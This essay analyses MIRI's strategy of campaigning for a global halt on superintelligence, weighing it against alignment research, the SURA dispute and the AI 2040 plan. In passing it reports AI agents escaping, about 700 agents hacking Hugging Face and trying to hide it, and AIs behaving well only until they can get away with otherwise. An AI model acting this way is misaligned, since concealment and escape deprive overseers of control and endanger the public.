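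The 2022 post, though despairing, also supports the defence. Yudkowsky explained there why someone might work hard on a plan that would almost certainly fail. His logarithmic scale doesn't change which project is best, because whatever raises the odds most also raises their logarithm most, but it gives people a reason to care about moving from a 1% chance to 2%. An organization that thinks this way can put most of its staff on a treaty without believing that a treaty is likely.

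Publishing the pessimistic post on April Fool's Day did make MIRI's real estimates harder to read. One reader of Bourgon's update welcomed the new strategy as "merely pessimistic" rather than a "misrepresentative resignation to death," and later apologized for the tone. A reply conceded that the April Fool's post had been needlessly confusing but denied that it was dishonest. That seems fair, since the post left readers unsure how literally to take it but didn't exaggerate anyone's hopes.

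### What MIRI tells a wider audience

MIRI's writing for the general public has a more hopeful tone. The last chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is called "Where There's Life, There's Hope." In the book's online supplement, the answer to whether some nations would reject a ban is "Not if they understand the threat." The supplement adds that the argument is not very hard to follow, and that stopping the race would not be unrealistic if world leaders came to believe it.

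This claim about feasibility assumes that leaders are already convinced. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that leaders might not be, but they don't estimate how likely it is that they will be. The condition is easier to miss elsewhere in the same answer, under the heading "This method has worked before." There they point out that the world has gone eighty years without a large nuclear war, contrary to what many experts predicted, and suggest that another eighty years without superintelligence might be enough. But countries kept building nuclear weapons during those eighty years. If a halt had a 2% risk of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting eighty years would be about one in five.

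Soares was more guarded in July 2026, when he commented on a rival plan for slowing AI down. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him as saying that a full shutdown "has a shot" once world leaders have seen convincing evidence and changed course. Soares could imagine people surviving that way if they were "especially competent and especially lucky." That is close to what Bourgon wrote in 2024, and to the admission by Scher and colleagues that the political will for a halt doesn't exist. MIRI's staff don't seem to have become much more optimistic about the overall odds. When they call a halt achievable, they mostly mean that it would work if governments wanted it.

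Yet MIRI usually describes alignment by its overall odds, as when it calls the research "extremely unlikely to succeed in time." Anyone who compares that sentence with the supplement's answer is weighing alignment with all its obstacles against a treaty with its main obstacle removed. The 2024 update gave the overall odds of both routes and called both low, so the inconsistency is more in how MIRI presents its views to the public than in the views themselves. Bourgon's update also warned against "piling on optimistic assumptions" and mentally living in a more hopeful world than the real one. The supplement's assumption about leaders won't mislead readers as long as they remember that it is an assumption.

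Campaigners have a reason to leave out the overall odds. A senator who hears that a treaty will almost certainly fail has little reason to be the first to support it, so publishing the forecast could make failure more likely. But donors and volunteers need those odds to choose between a campaign and something else. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has shown that someone can campaign for a plan while saying it probably won't happen. He explained, in a remark Mowshowitz also quotes, that "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good," even to people who probably won't listen.

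### From the least bad plan to most of the effort

Even if a treaty has the best odds of any plan, MIRI might do more good by working on something else. Its staff might be better at another kind of work, or campaigning for a treaty might make the other plans less likely to succeed.

A MIRI staff member raised the first of these concerns in a footnote to the strategy update. They agreed that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term, but thought that MIRI had a greater advantage in research. They wanted the research to support regulation, for example by working out which measurements a safety standard should use, and they wanted MIRI to hire more people to run experiments. They thought the public already had enough philosophical arguments about AI risk, but that government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies still needed technical evidence.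 They also expected more from changing minds at the companies and building a consensus among academics than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

MIRI has since followed part of this advice. Its technical governance team now does roughly the kind of research proposed in the footnote, including work on compute thresholds and verification. The forecast about regulation also looks reasonable, given that Bernie Sanders said more than two years later that the Senate had not seriously discussed the threat. But the alternative has not obviously done better. Leading figures at the AI companies signed a statement about extinction risk in 2023 and kept building AI, which suggests that persuading them of the danger is not enough to make them stop.

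A commenter on the update made a harsher objection, predicting that MIRI would gain little political influence but would succeed in discouraging people from technical research. Many people entered the field because of MIRI, so its pessimism could plausibly drive some of them out. Losing their research would matter little if MIRI is right about alignment, but the loss could be larger than anything the campaign achieves if Paul Christiano is right that some current approaches have a fair chance of working. MIRI can't answer this objection by citing its low opinion of alignment research, because that opinion is itself in dispute.

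Another reader asked whether extra effort should go into the technology that people would use a halt to develop. Yudkowsky and Soares both wanted people to pursue cognitive enhancement, possibly through *mind uploading*, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer. The reader argued that if a halt is likely to be short or fragile, researchers should start on this work before the halt begins. Someone else replied that uploading was many decades away and dangerous AI probably only a few years away. That is a good reason not to rely entirely on uploading, but the argument for preparing early still holds, and it applies to alignment research too. If no one is working on alignment when a halt begins, its first years will go to training researchers. MIRI's argument for putting a treaty first therefore doesn't justify neglecting the research that the treaty is supposed to make time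 for.

### The dispute over giving up the fallback

On October 31, 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander started a dispute over a similar question among people who all take the danger seriously. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) compares a global pause, preferably lasting decades, with a fallback for a world that fails to get one. Under the fallback, the leading AI companies would have to take alignment seriously and pause together for as long as their joint lead over less careful rivals lasted, which might be six months or only two. They would use the pause to study alignment with the help of AIs on the brink of superintelligence. Just before a rival caught up, they would release a superintelligence that they hoped was aligned. Alexander admits that this is dangerous, but he can't think of a better plan for a world that is still racing.

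Alexander calls the view he opposes SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness." On this view, an AI company that understands the danger must stop even if its rivals carry on. Its employees should resign, including those who work on alignment, and a country that understands the danger should restrict AI even if other countries don't. Alexander complains that supporters of SURA have no plan for what happens if the race continues without them. He thinks they are sacrificing the fallback for at most a tiny improvement in the chance of a global pause.

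Alexander wants people to work as hard as they can for a pause, because it offers the best chance of survival, while staying ready to carry out the fallback. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second choice is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment, though he accepts that they may fail to arrange it.

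His history of the subject also bears on the relabelling charge. He says that until about 2023 most people in AI safety thought a global pause had a slim chance and prepared for the fallback. After ChatGPT alerted the public, they "rightly concluded" that a pause was more likely than they had thought. So although he now criticizes the emphasis on a pause, he agrees that its prospects improved. This is one well-informed person's judgement, but it counts against the idea that only despair about alignment made a treaty look better.

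An example with invented numbers shows why people who agree about a pause can disagree about SURA. Suppose governments have a 5% chance of adopting a treaty, and a treaty leads to safety 27% of the time. If they don't adopt one, safety depends on the fallback. Suppose also that a campaign raises the chance of a treaty from 5% to 6% but reduces the fallback's chance of working by a tenth, for instance because careful researchers leave the leading companies.

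| Chance that the fallback works | Overall odds of safety before the campaign | Overall odds of safety after it |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| 2.6% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The campaign does harm if the fallback had more than a 2.6% chance of working, and otherwise it helps. MIRI's estimate of that chance would be near the bottom of the table, because MIRI expects alignment to take generations and the fallback allows months. Someone with Christiano's view of alignment would give an estimate nearer the top, though both could accept the same 5% chance of a treaty. So MIRI's decision to put so much into the treaty depends on its pessimism about alignment, even if its estimate of the treaty's odds doesn't. Showing that alignment is more promising than MIRI thinks would also weaken the argument for concentrating on a treaty.

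Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the table's assumption that the campaign damages the fallback. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that many of the actions Alexander criticizes help both plans, though not equally. He thinks extreme forms of SURA could harm the fallback but expects reasonable ones to help it on balance. He also thinks that people who resign and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. For example, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic led current employees to confirm some of what Coxon had said. If Mowshowitz is right, the campaign improves the odds in every row of the table, and there is no trade-off.

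But Mowshowitz concedes what he regards as Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival lies in handling the race well. He is also unsure whether alignment is close to hopeless in a race, though he respects people who think it is. He disagrees with Alexander mostly about what individuals should do. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. A person can hold that view without thinking that stopping will bring about a treaty.

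Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander criticized too weak a version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a company that stops work on making its AI more capable, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes the work if nobody follows. The company can define the pause to suit how its teams work, which is simpler than negotiating a definition with everyone else, and can later adjust it to match what other companies and countries are doing. This version preserves most of the fallback because the company keeps its researchers and loses only part of its lead.

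Irving also disputes the assumption that a company should find it easier to promise "we will stop if the others do" than simply to stop. The promise requires nothing until the others act, but the company must then act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which Irving says companies seldom do. Governments might have the same difficulty with a treaty. Leaders who say they would join a halt if their rivals did would still have to decide, from incomplete intelligence, whether the rivals had really stopped. A limited pause by one side would at least give the others something definite to respond to.

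MIRI's own arguments leave SURA with a limited role. MIRI holds that if its rivals carry on, a project that behaves responsibly only delays the disaster, so a company that stops alone does little good unless it influences others. MIRI also loses the least if the fallback is weakened, because it expects the fallback to fail.

The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, offers a different objection to the fallback. He argues that in practice it is the same as an ordinary race, because in both cases people who are sure they are the good side build dangerous AI as fast as they can to stay ahead of the bad side. He borrows Alexander's earlier distinction between weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, and weapons that work equally well for everyone, such as violence. He puts building superintelligence first in the second group, since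 any company or country can give itself the same justification. This is a strong objection to treating the fallback as harmless, because if every careful company has to stay in the lead to use it, preparing for it speeds up the race and leaves less time for a treaty. But the objection doesn't help someone who has tried and failed to get a pause, which is the situation Alexander had in mind.

### A plan that combines both routes

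In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan that relies on a treaty and on alignment research by AIs. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it "the least bad plan we currently know of." Alexander worked on the plan, which is further evidence that he takes a global agreement seriously.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* website describes a scenario that it recommends but does not predict. The United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies publish how they train their models, so both governments can see what everyone is doing and dozens of firms can catch up with the leaders. AI keeps improving until it surpasses the top human experts, around the mid-2030s, and then development pauses. A very large population of these AIs, working perhaps a hundred times faster than people, helps solve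 alignment. If somebody breaks the deal, data centers built since it began are to be destroyed, so that a new race would not start with far more computing power than the old one.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group believes people can only slow superintelligence, not prevent it. That makes the plan sound more different from MIRI's than it is, because the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment, according to the summary of an interview with Kokotajlo that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published.

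The authors also give the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these imply a 4 to 17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid total catastrophe. Kokotajlo compares the remaining danger to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but considers every alternative worse. This is the same kind of comparative claim that MIRI made in 2024, but with numbers. The authors still ask readers to support the plan despite these odds.

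The AI Futures group considered a full shutdown, which is roughly what MIRI wants, and decided against recommending it. They sympathize with the idea but think it would be hard to win support for and would not last. One author put the risk that an international slowdown or pause would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years at 35 to 40%. If that risk stayed constant, it would be about 9% a year, and the agreement would have only about a 6% chance of lasting thirty years in good condition. That is a serious problem for a plan that needs time for enhanced researchers to grow up. The AI Futures plan copes better with an early collapse, because after three years it would already have produced alignment research by better AIs, while a full halt would mainly have delayed advanced AI.

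The drawback of the AI Futures plan is that governments would have to keep deciding how capable an AI they could safely allow. A participant in an online discussion of the plan pointed out that a full halt needs only the simple rule that no one trains new AI until there is a very strong consensus that it is a good idea. The AI Futures plan needs officials who can repeatedly tell good safety arguments from bad ones while companies press them to continue. Another participant thought that a halt would provide a natural stopping point, and that letting AI go beyond it could weaken the deal. Governments have little experience of making such safety decisions well, so this is at least as large a worry as the risk of collapse.

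Soares called the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he had ever seen. But he expects people who work with AIs on alignment to arrive at wrong answers, and he doubts they would listen if the right answer was that modern methods can't safely produce a superintelligence. He still sees some value in trying the plan, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a full shutdown.

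His reply shows that MIRI's ranking of the routes is less fixed than its slogans suggest, since a partial agreement MIRI wouldn't choose could lead to the one it wants. Both groups think present alignment methods are inadequate, nobody should race to superintelligence, and an agreement between the United States and China is unlikely. The reply also shows that they disagree about whether AIs slightly better than human experts can be trusted to help. A ten-year slowdown may be enough if those AIs can be trusted, but otherwise the halt would need to last much longer, which makes it less likely to succeed.

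### What motives can explain

Some critics will suspect that MIRI turned to politics because it needed something to do. By 2021 its main research program had failed, but it still had staff, donors and a reputation, so it had a reason to find a new mission worthwhile. Campaigning for a treaty gave it one, and its projected spending for 2026 was slightly higher than its previous peak in 2020.

MIRI's behavior doesn't fit this explanation very well. An organization that cared mainly about its own survival could have exaggerated its research results, which few outsiders could judge. Instead, MIRI publicly admitted that its research had failed and scaled it back without a clear replacement. The new work also required skills that many of its staff didn't have. One reader of the 2024 update wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge could adapt.

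The wishful thinking that may have pushed MIRI toward a treaty after 2022 could also explain why it neglected politics for so long before then. For most of its history, MIRI had described a future in which a few exceptionally able people solved a problem that nobody else understood. That gave its members a flattering role and justified the mathematics they enjoyed. Negotiating with governments would have meant relying on people they regarded as hopeless at coordination.

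MIRI's need for a mission might explain its turn to a treaty, but its old view was just as convenient. Because these motives favor opposite conclusions, they don't help decide which of MIRI's judgements to correct. Other people in these disputes have motives on both sides too. Employees who stay at an AI company have a salary and an interesting job to protect, and those who resign may enjoy being right about something terrible. None of these motives changes the chance that China would accept inspectors or that an alignment method would work on a superintelligence.

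Suspicions about MIRI's motives are more useful for deciding which claims to check, especially where MIRI accepted weak evidence for a conclusion that suited it. Yudkowsky's untested belief that a halt had no popular support suited a research organization, and the secondhand reports that began to change his mind came just as MIRI was looking for a new plan. Of these two views, only the later one soon gained some support, from the public response to his article in TIME.

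## Whether political setbacks are counted like technical ones

MIRI has already given up on one ambitious research program, and its reasons can serve as a standard for judging its treaty campaign. The program began in 2017. Developers then, as now, trained most advanced AI by *gradient descent*, which adjusts a network's numbers in many small steps to reduce its errors. The resulting systems work, but nobody can read those numbers to see how. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) wrote that MIRI was seeking "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization," meaning a method as widely useful as gradient descent but transparent from the start.

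MIRI's engineers wrote software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test these ideas. They did not expect it to compete with ordinary AI, and Soares said it was "not going to sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon." They wanted what he called *deconfusion*, the ability to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, but a good student today can avoid their mistakes because later mathematicians worked out the right concepts. MIRI hoped to do the same for alignment before anyone built AGI.

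Outsiders could hardly have judged this kind of progress. Soares conceded that the evidence for it was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations, though MIRI's staff believed they knew which small achievements would show that they were on the right track. None of them expected the research to fail soon, and some thought it might eventually lead to a way of addressing every basic problem of alignment.

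Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed," meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. No experiment had refuted the idea. Soares couldn't tell whether the project had failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and he and many colleagues still had some hope for the theory.

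MIRI gave up the research program in large part because Soares thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. He thought researchers in that position should give up and look for projects with a real chance of success. MIRI had no such project ready. It had given the program less than four years, or about five counting the earlier work it grew out of.

So MIRI stopped a research program that might have been right, before it had a better alternative, because results were coming too slowly. Its January 2024 strategy update states a general version of this demanding rule: if an old MIRI belief or strategy turns out to be wrong, "we should just ditch" it and move on (MIRI, 2024).

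### What failure would mean for the campaign

Yudkowsky's article in TIME came out three years and nine months ago, so the campaign for a halt has lasted about as long as the research program had when Soares gave up on it. MIRI could fairly ask for another year, because it didn't publish its new strategy until January 2024. But it should be able to say by now what would count as failure.

MIRI's communications strategy defines success as a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI but doesn't define failure. MIRI believes that "nothing less than this" will prevent disaster, and sets no deadline except "before it is too late." Taken literally, this means the campaign can fail only when somebody builds a superintelligence, which MIRI believes would leave nobody alive to learn from the failure.

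MIRI used to hold its research to a more exacting standard. It published yearly forecasts of its progress in each area, which anyone could compare with the results at the end of the year. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) announced that the researcher Scott Garrabrant was taking over the forecasting from Soares and had divided the alignment work into five categories. MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal contains no similar forecasts for the campaign, although legislators' votes are easier to measure than progress in the theory of agency.

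Applying the 2020 rule to politics would mean asking whether governments are moving fast enough to agree on a halt before superintelligence arrives. The answer depends on which events count as progress. A senator can express alarm without promising anything, a company can make a promise that isn't legally binding, and a legislature can pass a law that doesn't affect the race to superintelligence.

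### Attention

The campaign has done best at getting attention. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed it. This statement is better evidence for MIRI than the one-sentence statement of 2023, because the earlier one didn't call for a halt. But the signers could not impose a ban, and most had little to lose from one.

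Interest rose sharply in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Chivers (2026) quoted Paul Christiano in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term." MIRI wrote on its updates page that "the global conversation on AI has begun," citing Coxon, a series of incidents with rogue AIs, and calls by chief executives and over a thousand employees of AI companies for a possible slowdown.

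*You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) describes a year of lobbying in Canada for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Ishual personally briefed more than 135 of the country's roughly 428 members of parliament and senators, nearly a third, for at least half an hour each. More than 40 parliamentarians, roughly a tenth, now publicly support ControlAI's statement. This is good evidence that legislators will listen to the argument, but it doesn't show how many would vote for a ban that put their constituents out of work, and Canada does not lead in AI.

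### Voluntary promises

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in November when they signed a public statement calling it "not a safe AI company," as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A treaty would not have to rely on such commitments, but the episode shows how easily a developer can withdraw a promise that nobody else can enforce.

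By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing that "we must slow the pace" at which AI improves. His proposals, as summarized in *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026), include outside evaluators inside every leading company, common safety standards within democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. OpenAI and xAI supported the call, and Washington rejected it, according to *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook* (Linford, 2026).

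President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies on September 29, but its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Auditors inside the companies could later become useful to a treaty's inspectors. But for now the accord concerns how carefully the companies develop more powerful AI, and they can meet all its deadlines without slowing down.

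OpenAI went further on November 30, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

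Two leading rivals were discussing a ceiling in public, which MIRI could hardly have expected in 2023, but they immediately disagreed about how to measure it. A few days of argument is far too little to show that they can't find a measure. If they are still arguing in a year, that would be a reason to be less confident that governments could agree on one. Unlike MIRI's proposal, this one lets companies continue past each limit once they have shown that their safeguards are adequate, which MIRI thinks nobody can yet judge.

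### Binding law

Europe has binding rules on AI under the EU's AI Act. MIRI's governance team joined the working groups for the act's code of practice and tried to make the rules more relevant to misaligned AI. The act regulates how companies develop and sell AI but does not forbid anyone from working toward superintelligence.

Bills have appeared quickly in the United States, but none has advanced so far. In April, Bernie Sanders complained that the Senate was not seriously discussing the danger, and by early September he had announced a bill with Representative Greg Casar. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes efforts to pass bans in the US and the UK.

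The timing of the Sanders bill also showed how little urgency other legislators felt. It came in the same week as news of another group of rogue OpenAI agents, but the Senate was on recess until September 14, as Irwin (2026) noted in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*. Later that month, Oliphant (2026) described the president's position as "full speed ahead" in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*.

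Three other major proposals had reached Congress by December 4, and none was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It is still a discussion draft with a single Republican backer. Any of the three would give the US part of the off switch that MIRI wants without committing the country to using one.

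### Steps toward a halt

A halt would need China as well as the United States, and Beijing has sent conflicting signals. In September the foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as "fearmongering." Linford notes that the essay had also urged Washington to impede China, so the ministry may have objected to that more than to slowing down. In November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post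 *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

The essay matters because publishing such a warning makes it easier for a party to justify an agreement later. But the essay could equally justify more control over AI inside China, or suspicion of American AI. Gunitsky (2026) mentions in *We're all going to die?* that China's minister of state security had recently written about the threat American AI posed to Chinese infrastructure. A government that fears a rival's AI may want either a treaty or better AI of its own.

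None of these events committed either country to limit training, count its chips or admit the other's inspectors. The bans proposed in the US and the UK aim directly at stopping superintelligence, but they are still only proposals. Almost everything that has happened since 2023 counts as attention or voluntary promises.

How much this should change anyone's mind depends on what they expected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone initially puts the chance that the major governments will adopt a treaty at 5%. They think a burst of public alarm and voluntary promises like this one had a 90% chance of happening if a treaty is on its way and a 60% chance if it isn't, since governments under pressure usually offer something easy. They think a binding limit on training had a 40% chance of passing by now if a treaty is on its way and a 2% chance if it isn't.

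| Evidence | Chance of a treaty |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Alarm and promises alone | 7.3% |
| No binding limit on training | 3.1% |
| Both | 4.6% |

The two pieces of evidence nearly cancel out, though the combined estimate assumes they are independent. A campaigner who counts only the alarm and a skeptic who counts only the missing law can therefore both claim support from the same three years. A binding limit by itself would have raised the estimate to 51%, because such a law would be very unlikely if no treaty were coming.

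### What the public says it wants

Shortly before it published the Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults and reported that 64% wanted developers either to wait until superhuman AI is proven safe and controllable or never to build it. With a sample that large, chance alone would rarely move the result by more than about two percentage points, so the doubt is about what respondents meant by their answers.

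The figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want proof of safety first, and the second group might accept a company's assurances even if MIRI considered them worthless. A person could also give either answer without supporting an international treaty, Chinese inspectors in American data centers or air strikes on countries that refuse to join. Another poll, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), is about the speed of AI development, and someone who thinks it too fast might be satisfied with the White House accord.

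MIRI has also measured opinion itself on a small scale. It reported in its June 2026 newsletter that a book talk by Soares at Harvard "made waves," citing a survey of the audience's views on extinction risk before and after. Surveying the same people twice is a sensible way to find out whether a talk persuades anyone. But people who go to a book talk have chosen to hear the argument, and their answers right after the talk don't show what they will think in a month.

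In November 2026, MIRI launched an advertising campaign for an audience that is harder to persuade. According to *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), MIRI plans to show its video in cinemas and advertise outdoors in New York. rcc likes the idea but complains that the video mainly persuades people that extinction would be bad, because it doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would kill anyone. Another LessWrong user thought the video would work on people who already distrust AI companies. Surveying ordinary cinemagoers before and after they see it could settle this disagreement, which is easier to test than most disputes about alignment.

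### How MIRI and the pessimists read the record

MIRI assessed its own success cautiously in its 2025 fundraising appeal. It wrote that it was too early to assess the book's impact confidently, but that there were "promising signs." It said that news reports about AI companies now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, that conversations with policymakers felt more productive than a year before, and that several members of Congress had said the book affected their thinking. MIRI did not yet know how much of this would lead to action, and it wrote that world leaders were a long way from coordinating a response. It also said that media coverage was not the goal.

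In the comments, a potential donor asked which of MIRI's past projects had succeeded and how anyone could tell. An employee, who was not speaking for MIRI as a whole, called both the book and the old Agent Foundations research a "slam dunk." The employee thought a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. This employee treated politics and research alike, crediting the mathematical work for influencing how other researchers discuss agency, though it had not solved alignment, and the book, though it had not produced a treaty.

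That is a reasonable way to judge a project, but it is much more lenient than the 2020 rule. By the employee's standard, the campaign's bestseller is already a success, while under the standard that ended the 2017 program it matters only if it brings a halt closer fast enough. The same employee thought MIRI's private estimates of whether a project would work had been fairly accurate, but nobody outside MIRI can check its estimates for the campaign unless it publishes some of them.

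The September 2026 retrospective by Yudkowsky and colleagues began "in celebration of still being alive and fighting." Its review of the year opens with developments in AI. Programmers' agents had learned to automate tasks that take hours, and by March Anthropic had stumbled upon the fact that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation-state. Agents then escaped in the summer. This news helps a campaign by making the danger look closer and more believable, but it also means the campaign has less time left.

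In July, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and often tried to hide what they had done. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares found this encouraging because the public could watch some of what he had warned about come true, apparently without permanent damage. He still thought it more than 50% likely that humanity has less than a decade left, but he denied that disaster was inevitable.

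Supporters of a treaty can treat a failure of alignment as good news for politics without being inconsistent, since frightened governments are more likely to act. But anyone who gains hope when a warning arrives should lose some if governments then do little about it. Five months after the attack, governments had produced a voluntary accord and several bills. That is some progress, and five months is a short time for legislation, but supporters can't keep counting the same incident as a promising sign indefinitely.

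Some pessimists think the record already shows that politics is too slow. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects superintelligence around early 2028 if nobody slows it down, and concludes that in many possible futures only a pause or drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months would avert catastrophe. Jurkovic argues that most nontechnical people working on AI safety are doing things that won't pay off by then, and would rather they pressure the AI companies directly or lobby the state of California. In Jurkovic's view, lobbying the federal government would become one of the best options only after an incident about ten times as serious as the Hugging Face attack.

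A treaty with China is not among these recommendations. If Jurkovic is right about the dates, the rule MIRI followed in 2020, when its research proved too slow, would require it to move its main effort elsewhere again. MIRI could object that a pause in California or at a few companies would only let others catch up. That is a good reason not to rely on such a pause for long, but a treaty would still take just as long to reach, and a short pause might allow more time to negotiate one.

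Ferguson, a historian, is pessimistic for a different reason. He writes that when everyone starts talking about an issue, the probability of rational decisions about it usually "goes to zero," and he considers the sudden agreement on slowing down a bad sign. If that were generally true, MIRI's campaign would be harming its own cause. But his claim is more a quip than a finding, and the film that Bourgon credits with changing Reagan's mind about nuclear war is a counterexample. Still, the quickest response to the alarm was a set of promises that required nobody to stop, which fits Ferguson's worry.

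MIRI's forecasts of public reactions have mostly been too gloomy. Before 2023 it underestimated how interested the public and senators would be. In 2026 Coxon asked Soares for advice a day or two before resigning. Soares suggested organizing coworkers instead, and now says he is "super glad" that Coxon ignored him. These were all underestimates, so MIRI has some reason to raise its forecasts. But they concerned whether people would pay attention, and MIRI has had no comparable surprise about a government giving up something valuable.

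### A good poll and a well-behaved small model

If researchers found a training method that made a small AI model reliably honest, MIRI would doubt that it works on a superintelligence, because a small model has little ability to deceive anyone and nothing to gain from trying. A poll favoring a halt has a similar weakness, because people answer it while a halt requires no sacrifice from them, before companies advertise against it, parties take sides or share prices fall. Anyone who demands a reason to think the training method will work on a superintelligence should also demand a reason to think public support will survive those pressures.

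Some differences favor the poll. The people who answer it belong to the public that would have to support a treaty, whereas a superintelligence may work quite differently from the small model. Pollsters can also repeat the question as a treaty's downsides become clearer. Nobody dies if support turns out to be shallow, which justifies acting on weaker evidence in politics but doesn't improve the evidence.

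Official statements deserve more suspicion than polls, because governments have reasons to mislead. MIRI warns that an AI might behave well only until it can get away with behaving badly. A government that wants its rival to slow down could likewise say it favors cooperation while continuing its own AI development in secret. MIRI advertises a memo on its updates page, revised in October 2026, that collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures as signs that China has been willing to engage on AI governance since 2017. The memo is a useful answer to people who say that China would never talk, but favorable quotations are weak evidence that China would accept a halt, just as an AI's most reassuring answers are weak evidence that it is safe.

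MIRI's 2025 appeal handled this better than the memo, since it separated encouraging conversations from action and did not claim that the conversations showed a treaty was likely. The 2020 update was harsher about alignment, reporting that MIRI's leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most proposals from other researchers. Their long experience with failed proposals may justify some of that difference. But they have far less experience of diplomacy, which should make them less sure how to judge promising signs in politics.

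MIRI's best defense of its patience with politics is that political change often comes suddenly, so a few slow years are only weak evidence that a treaty will fail. The same can be true of research. Researchers took decades to adopt ReLU, Yudkowsky's own example of the kind of idea that alignment is missing. If long stretches without visible progress are normal in both politics and research, MIRI should be as reluctant to give up on alignment research for its slowness as it is to give up on a treaty. It could still argue that alignment research has too little time, but diplomats have just as little time under Jurkovic's dates.

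### Results that should lower confidence in a treaty

Supporters of a treaty could reasonably accept the results below as bad news. The second column separates doubts that governments will want a treaty from doubts that one would work if they did.

| Result | What it should make less likely |
|---|---|
| Support for a halt collapses in polls that mention inspections, lost income and the risk of war | That governments will want a treaty |
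| Legislators who signed statements vote against a ban when one reaches them | That governments will want a treaty |
| An incident much worse than the Hugging Face attack leads to no binding limit in the US or China within a year | That governments will want a treaty |
| AI companies miss the accord's deadlines, or obstruct the auditors, and nothing happens to them | That governments will enforce one |
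| The US and China publicly commit to a limit but can't agree on how to measure or inspect it | That a treaty would work |
| Someone trains a dangerous model with less computing power than MIRI's draft allows | That a treaty would work |

The third result is the most informative of those that bear on political will. MIRI often says that a frightening near miss could produce the missing political will, so if a very frightening one didn't, that hope would lose much of its basis. A weak response to a mild incident is compatible with almost any view. The last result would be the most damaging overall, because more campaigning could not fix it.

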